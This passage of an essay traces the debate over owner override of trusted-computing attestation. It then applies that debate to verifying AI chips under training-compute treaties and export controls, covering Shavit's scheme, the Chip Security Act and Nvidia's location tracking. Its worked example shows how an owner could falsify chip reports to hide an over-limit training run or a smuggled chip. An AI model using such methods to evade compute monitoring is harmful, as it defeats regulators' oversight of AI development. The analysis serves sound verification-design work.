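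Bechtold, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in January 2005, called this a pretty powerful argument and had found no good response to it. He also thought Schoen should have admitted that every technical remedy had faults. Some limited what the platform could do, and others cost too much or worked only for certain software. In his view, the task was to compare technical, legal and business remedies and choose the second-best, and he had seen little work on that.

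The TCG's partial response was to encourage "open, objective certification" of the software that a TPM measures. A small developer could then pay for one certificate and show it to every verifier, which would put the cost back on the developer, who has a reason to pay it. But verifiers would have to accept the certificate, and because any change to a program changes its hash, the developer might need a new one for every update, which a company could budget for more easily than a group of volunteers could.

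### Promises between companies

The industry's most serious objection to override concerned businesses rather than consumers. It is known mainly from Schoen's account of his talks with TCG members. Suppose a manufacturer sends confidential designs to a supplier, and the supplier agrees by contract to open them only with software that prevents copying. Attestation lets the manufacturer check that the supplier is using that software. With override, the supplier could appear to be using it while running something else, so its promise would be worth less to both companies. Unlike a customer facing a dominant website, the supplier may have negotiated the restriction and received something in return.

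Schoen thought this market was mostly speculative, but he looked for a design that would serve it without exposing the public to the same demands. One proposal was to limit trust to registered parties. In the TCG's design, anyone can verify the certificate showing that a TPM is genuine. Schoen suggested that only specified organisations should be able to verify it, after taking some deliberate step offline. Independent third parties, not the chip's manufacturer, would issue certificates that worked only within that group. A company could then let its parent company trust its PCs without letting a mass-market software publisher do so.

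Schoen had not worked out a mechanism, and some TCG members had already said they would find any such proposal absurd because it made trust slower and more expensive to establish. He thought the expense was useful because it would discourage companies from asking the general public for attestations. It would discourage a large film service less if customers could register once, when they opened an account.

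His other compromise was the slow attestation, an idea he took from proposals to limit spam by making each email cost the sender some computing time. The sequential puzzle he had in mind for verifiers was the time-lock puzzle of Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner. The solver starts with a number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q:

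a → a² → a⁴ → … → a^(2^t) (mod n)

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. Whoever sets the puzzle knows p and q, and can find the answer quickly by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Such a scheme would let a TPM produce an attestation with little computation, while making verification as slow as the designer wanted.

This prevents a firm from speeding up one check, but the firm can still check a thousand customers at once with a thousand computers. Each customer has to wait, which would take too long for a web page but perhaps not for a film subscription. A provider might also need only one slow check per customer. After confirming that the approved player was running, it could give that player a secret to keep in sealed storage and ask for the secret from then on. Schoen recognised that slow attestation would fail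 if some other property of the TPM could be used in place of attestation, and he was unsure whether the existing design could prevent that.

### The TCG's principles

The TCG published rules for good behaviour, titled *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles*. The document was dated May 2005 but appeared in June, according to *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, an August 2005 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The TCG asked for security, privacy, interoperability, data portability, owner control and ease of use. Owners had to opt in, and the reporting mechanism was to be "fully under the owner's control", though the TCG did not propose letting owners choose the report's content.

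The published text stated that using coercion "to effectively force the use of the TPM capabilities" was not appropriate. The 2004 draft had also criticised coercion, but allowed it where it was "completely appropriate", which seemed to depend on whether an industry thought it necessary for staying in business. Schoen objected that most firms describe all their important decisions as necessary for staying in business. He also expected a race to the bottom, in which each firm would demand attestations for fear that its competitors would gain an advantage by doing so.

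The wording on compatibility improved between the two versions. The draft let programs refuse to work with others only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen had asked to whom a company must articulate them, since two engineers could do so in private and treat the conversation as a trade secret. The published text required the goals to be "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available".

The good-practice rules did not settle what counted as security. Schneier asked whether "security" meant protecting users from malicious code, media companies from copying or software vendors from competition, because the technology could serve all three. Schoen had gone further, arguing that any outcome can be a security goal for somebody. For example, a platform developer might regard people who write unauthorised tools for disabled users as attackers.

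Bechtold reviewed the published principles for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society and thought the TCG deserved applause for admitting to conflicts that nobody could fully resolve, such as that between security and moving data freely. But the TCG relied on notices and consumer choice without explaining what would happen where competition was weak, and it had no means of punishing anyone. It conceded that it could do little to stop a determined manufacturer from subverting the principles.

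Schoen had already criticised Intel for the same weakness. He pointed out that Intel also licensed DTCP, a technology for protecting films and music, under a binding contract 49 pages long, more than a dozen times the length of its LaGrande policy. Intel and its partners could evidently impose detailed rules on other companies when copyright was at stake. Ross Anderson similarly argued to the TCG at a conference in Berlin in January 2005 that it could have controlled the uses of its technology through licences. Bechtold was sceptical, because the TCG owned no patents that it could license and its members were unlikely to pool theirs. He concluded that the principles might be the best the TCG could do.

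Bechtold also noticed that it can be unclear who counts as the owner, which matters for Schoen's remedy as well. Mobile phone companies had reasons to treat a customer's handset as part of their network. If the phone company is the owner and the customer only a user, owner control protects the company, and the company would also hold the owner override. The TCG proposed dividing the TPM's functions among several owners but did not explain who would decide how to divide them.

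Schneier liked the principles on the whole, but he accused Microsoft of stalling them. By his account, the TCG drafted them in the autumn of 2003 and reviewed them in early 2004, and Microsoft then delayed publication by demanding more review. He said Microsoft had also kept them from applying to the TCG's specifications for software that works without a TPM. The only explanation he could think of was that Microsoft wanted to keep the principles from applying to Vista, the next version of Windows. He offered no direct evidence of that motive. One reader replied that Microsoft had no need to stall a voluntary document, since it could say it had designed Vista earlier. Microsoft did not answer repeated requests for comment over two days, according to The Register's *Trusted Computing standards won't apply to Vista*.

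When another reader objected that the principles could not be enforced, Schneier argued that governments could enforce them by buying only computers that complied. The Trusted Computing Group later extended the principles to all its specifications, for software as well as hardware. Its website dates these editions to January 2011, about four years after Vista went on sale.

### What happened to the hardware

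The TCG changed its hardware to answer one group of critics, who were worried about privacy. In the original design, an outside company replaced the chip's identity with a pseudonym. The TCG then developed Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. Schoen welcomed anonymity but considered it second-best for the general public. A bank can still refuse a particular browser without knowing who is using it.

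The industry did not adopt owner override. Version 1.2 of the TPM had an optional command that let owners erase the chip's endorsement key and create another. Wiseman listed the command among the version's new functions, and it resembles Kursawe and Stüble's proposal for replacing the key. But the manufacturer's certificate covers only the original key, so a verifier that requires the certificate can reject the new key.

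The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) explains TPM 2.0's defence against false reports. Every attestation that the chip generates begins with a fixed value. A "restricted" key can sign only hashes that the chip has computed itself, and the chip will not use it to sign outside data that begins with that value. If the bank's customer writes her own report containing H(P || a), the TPM will not sign it with a restricted key.

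An unrestricted key will sign the false report. The TCG warns recipients that the key's holder could have forged the attestation, so they have to trust the holder instead of the key. Schoen wanted attestations to have almost exactly this meaning, but a key's type is part of its public description, so the bank can demand a restricted key. Owners can therefore choose the content of their reports only when the verifier has agreed to trust them.

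The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has kept to this approach. Its *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) requires every attestation system to protect its evidence from alteration and to start from a component that someone, typically its manufacturer, has vouched for. It also covers "implicit attestation", in which a device proves its state by using a secret that is available only in that state. Schoen had suggested something similar in 2004 as a replacement for attestation, with the safeguard that only the owner would know what each secret meant. The TCG removes that safeguard by requiring an endorsement from which verifiers can learn what successful use of the secret proves.

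### Websites, phones and games

In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to the web. A site could ask a visitor's browser for a signed token in which a third party, such as the operating system's maker, vouched for the device and its software. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots and advertising fraud. The EFF responded with an article whose title, *Your Computer Should Say What You Tell It To Say*, sums up Schoen's second meaning of control. The EFF warned that sites would turn away people without an approved browser and operating system, and that it would be harder for new browsers to get started.

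Google's engineers had considered a safeguard relevant to the secret ballot argument. Browsers would withhold the token on a small random share of visits, so a site that refused everyone without a token would also lose some approved visitors. The site couldn't tell those visitors from people who had declined to attest. How well this worked would depend on the size of the share, because a site might accept losing a few percent of visits. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023.

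Attestation has gone further on phones. Through Google's Play Integrity service, an Android app can check whether it is running on a device that Google has certified, and some banking apps refuse to run if it isn't. People who install an independent version of Android, such as the security-focused GrapheneOS, can fail this check however carefully they maintain their phones. In 2025 Google strengthened the service by relying on hardware-backed evidence for phones with Android 13 or later. People who use independent versions are in the same position as the bank's customer with browser B, and they cannot have their software give another name, as OmniWeb's users did.

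On PCs, the demand has come from games. Activision released *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in November 2025 and required PC players to have TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software during start-up. Activision verifies these settings by remote attestation through Microsoft's servers, so a cheater cannot simply alter the check on the PC. Schoen had conceded in 2003 that owner override would make this use impossible. Many players want the check because they lose to cheaters, but a player who prefers an operating system that Activision does not support must give up either that system or the game.

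## Why verifying the use of AI chips needs reports that owners cannot falsify

Activision wants truthful reports from gaming PCs because some players gain by cheating. Governments have a similar problem with AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, and researchers have proposed international limits on how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. To enforce either rule, someone has to find out where the chips are or what they are computing.

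Schoen wrote about PCs in 2003, so applying owner override to these chips means extrapolating from his paper. The argument has four steps:

1. A regulator or treaty partner needs to know where a chip is or what it computes, and relies on a report from the chip.
2. The chip's owner may gain if the report is false.
3. With owner override, a valid report shows only that the chip was in the reported state or that the owner chose to report it.
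4. An owner willing to lie in a written declaration would be just as willing to use the override.

A report is evidence of compliance only if compliant owners are likelier than cheats to produce it. The ratio that matters is

P(valid report | compliant) / P(valid report | cheating)

Without an override, the lower probability is close to zero and the ratio is large. With an override, both probabilities are close to one, so the report is no better evidence than a signed letter from the owner and should not change the regulator's mind. The report would still rule out some changes made without the owner's knowledge, such as those made by a hacker stealing computing time, but it would not help the regulator detect cheating by the owner.

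### A training run larger than declared

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. A company has a data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It declares that it will train a model on 20,000 of them for 100 days and use the other 30,000 to answer customers' requests. The declared run comes to

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

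which the treaty permits. In fact the company trains the model on all 50,000 chips. That comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show how long it ran or on how many chips. The treaty body therefore approves two programs: a training program with hash t, which counts its operations, and a serving program with hash s, which can answer requests but cannot train. If the company cannot falsify attestations, it is caught, because the 30,000 chips can help with the training only if they run something other than the serving program, and their attestations will then show a hash other than s.

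With an override, the company orders those 30,000 chips to report H(P || s), where P is again the register's value before the last program loads. The treaty body's checks all succeed, as the bank's did. The reports match the written declaration because the company chose the contents of both. Schoen's requirement that the owner be physically present guards against viruses and remote intruders, but it would not slow the company much, since the company has staff in the building.

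### Which AI uses could live with an override

An AI company may want to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves. It can keep them encrypted and release the key only to machines that attest to running approved software. The company both owns the machines and reads the reports, so a false report would deceive only the company. Wagner called this owner-directed attestation. Override is harmless here as long as the company guards the owner's credentials. Its own employees could misuse them, so it might divide the credentials among several people.

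When customers send data to a cloud provider, however, an owner override would let the provider deceive them. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects a customer's data from the provider that owns the machine. The customer checks an attestation before sending anything. With an override, the provider could report the protected configuration while running one that copies the data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, also depends on attestations that the machine's owner cannot falsify. An iPhone sends an AI request only to servers that attest to running software Apple has listed publicly.

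Verifying limits on AI training resembles distributed computing, a use of attestation that Schoen agreed to give up. According to his comparison table, attestation could protect both the confidentiality of data, which the cloud customer needs, and the integrity of calculations on computers owned by untrustworthy parties. A treaty body needs something close to the integrity of calculations, because it needs a truthful account of a computation from someone who may gain by inventing one. SETI@home could send the same task to two volunteers and compare their answers, but a treaty body can't check an undeclared training run this way because there is no second copy.

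Location checks for export controls are closest to Schoen's example of cheating in network games, because the participant with the most to hide supplies the report. If the owner's software states where the chip is, override makes the statement worthless. But a check can also use timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. The signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of T milliseconds means that the chip is at most 150 × T kilometres away, even if the owner delays the reply. A reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

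The narrowest form of override would not defeat this check, because it changes the software values in a report and leaves the key inside the chip. "Owner gets key" would defeat it, because the owner could leave a copy of the key on a computer in Singapore and ship the chip to Shenzhen. An override that concealed changes to the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would also defeat the check if the altered firmware could read the key.

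### What the proposals ask of attestation

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early detailed scheme for monitoring training. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Owners would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to show which declared run had produced each fingerprint. Inspectors could test the records by repeating short stretches of training. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales, so that nobody could build a hidden data centre.

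Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. If one chip in ten has taken part in an undeclared run and inspectors check 50 at random, the chance that they miss every one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But they also need proof that the approved firmware wrote the logs. An owner with an override could install firmware that leaves the undeclared run out of the log and have the chip attest that it is running the approved version, and all 50 logs would look clean.

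In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They proposed combining remote attestation with operating licences that a chip would have to renew to keep working normally. They argued that this required neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and that chips already on sale had much of the necessary technology. Attestation would have to show that the chip was running genuine, current firmware, because altered firmware could ignore an expired licence.

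James Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple went further in 2025 with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which proposed putting a second processor beside each AI chip to monitor it, with both inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. While a TPM reports which program loaded, this processor would report what the program did, for example that a training run stayed under 10²⁶ operations, and it could also enforce the limit. Researchers with physical access to machines have repeatedly undermined attestation on commercial hardware, so this kind of verification requires physical protection as well as the absence of an owner override.

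### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

American legislators have concentrated on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that either location tracking or inventory monitoring covers exported advanced AI chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed from the lawmakers involved to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

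The Chip Security Act does not require attestation. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's critique, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic on-site audits count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, "company attestations" and signals that locate a chip when it comes online. The company attestations appear to be written statements, not hardware reports. If so, the weakest option relies on the owner's word, as would a hardware report that the owner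 could override.

Nvidia at first opposed controls built into its chips. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such controls would give hackers a way in. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. Reber was responding more to demands for remote shutdown than to demands for attestation, and he exempted optional software that the user controls. Intel and the TCG had made roughly the same distinction in 2003 and 2004. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately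 that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this.

NVIDIA has since built much of what the bill describes. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025 as an option, uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is at its authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify their identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the requirement was a change from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

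Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but not one warehouse from the next. The delays are harder to falsify than the server data, because that data comes from the machine of an owner who has a motive to change it.

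A larger gap is that smugglers have no reason to install the tool. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A customer who resells a registered chip can stop it from reporting, which leaves the missing reports as the useful evidence. A regulator can act on missing reports only if every chip has to report and somebody visits when one stops.

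### Checks that an override would leave intact

Inspectors and registries do not depend on what a chip reports. A registry lists each chip's serial number, buyer and approved site, and an inspector can visit the site and look for the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. NVIDIA also checks customers' sites after shipment, but it is not an ideal inspector because it profits from the sales.

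Counting chips even helps a little with training limits. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre would need about 29,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so inspectors who found only 10,000 could rule out a breach in that time. In the example, they would find all 50,000 chips where the company said they were, but they would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

Equipment that the owner does not control could show whether the 30,000 supposed serving chips are helping the 20,000 training chips train a model. If they were, a meter on the cables between the two groups would record heavy traffic where there should be little, because chips training one model constantly exchange intermediate results. The meter would not need to read the contents, and the company's override would not change its readings.

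This approach still needs a meter that the company cannot tamper with, but it is consistent with Schoen's principle if the treaty body owns the meter. The meter then reports truthfully to its own owner, and the company keeps full control of its chips. The company might still refuse the meter, because traffic patterns can reveal commercial secrets.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues list six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. An owner override would defeat only the first. Verification in general therefore does not require chips whose reports owners cannot falsify, although Baker and colleagues add that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested under attack. Such chips are most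 valuable where a regulator wants to know what chips at many sites are computing without stationing people or equipment at each one.

### Does Schoen's objection carry over?

Schoen's case against attestation was strongest where a verifier had market power and its customers had no say in its terms. A cloud company that owns AI chips in a large data centre can employ lawyers, negotiate with Nvidia and lobby Congress, which a Samba developer or a bank's customer could not do. Schoen also objected to private companies making rules that served their own interests, whereas legislators debate an export law in public and companies can challenge it in court.

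Schoen's comparison with the secret ballot also works differently for states that agree to limit training. Voters are safer when none of them can prove how they voted, but each of these states will hold back only if it can check that the others are doing the same. An honest state therefore gains from being able to prove what its chips are doing, as does the supplier who promised to protect a manufacturer's designs.

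But public rules and vendors' terms are hard to separate. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is a condition of doing business with the company, announced while the bill was still pending. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A tool that customers could decline in 2025 became compulsory for some of them within a year or so, much as Schoen expected to happen with attestation on PCs.

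Hardware that can prove to a regulator what software a chip runs can prove it to anyone else able to check the report. Nvidia could use such reports to refuse support to customers who run a competitor's software, as Microsoft could have used them to exclude Samba. Governments may also want more than reports. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence, which would be checked before they could connect. A government could then stop a chip by withholding its licence, for any reason the law allowed at the time. AI chips also may not stay with a few large owners, because data centres sell old equipment to smaller ones.

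Letting owners override the reports sent to everyone except the regulator would reduce part of this risk. Kursawe and Stüble's sealed copy suggests how to do this. The owner could choose the values that vendors and customers see, while the chip attached the true values, encrypted so that only the treaty body or regulator could read them. Unlike the court in their example, the regulator would open every report on arrival, because compensation after a forbidden training run would come too late. This applies Schoen's idea of limiting trust to registered parties, with the law deciding who is registered. The override would protect owners from Nvidia but not from a government that later widened its demands.

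Owners would also have to trust hardware they cannot easily examine. Schoen raised this as a separate problem in 2003 and credited it to Ruediger Weiss. A manufacturer could secretly depart from the published design, and a security chip could leak its owner's secrets through channels nobody can detect, including its attestations. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having built any. Petrie and colleagues propose a fully open-source design so that rival states can inspect it, but each state would still need a way to confirm that the chips it receives match that design.
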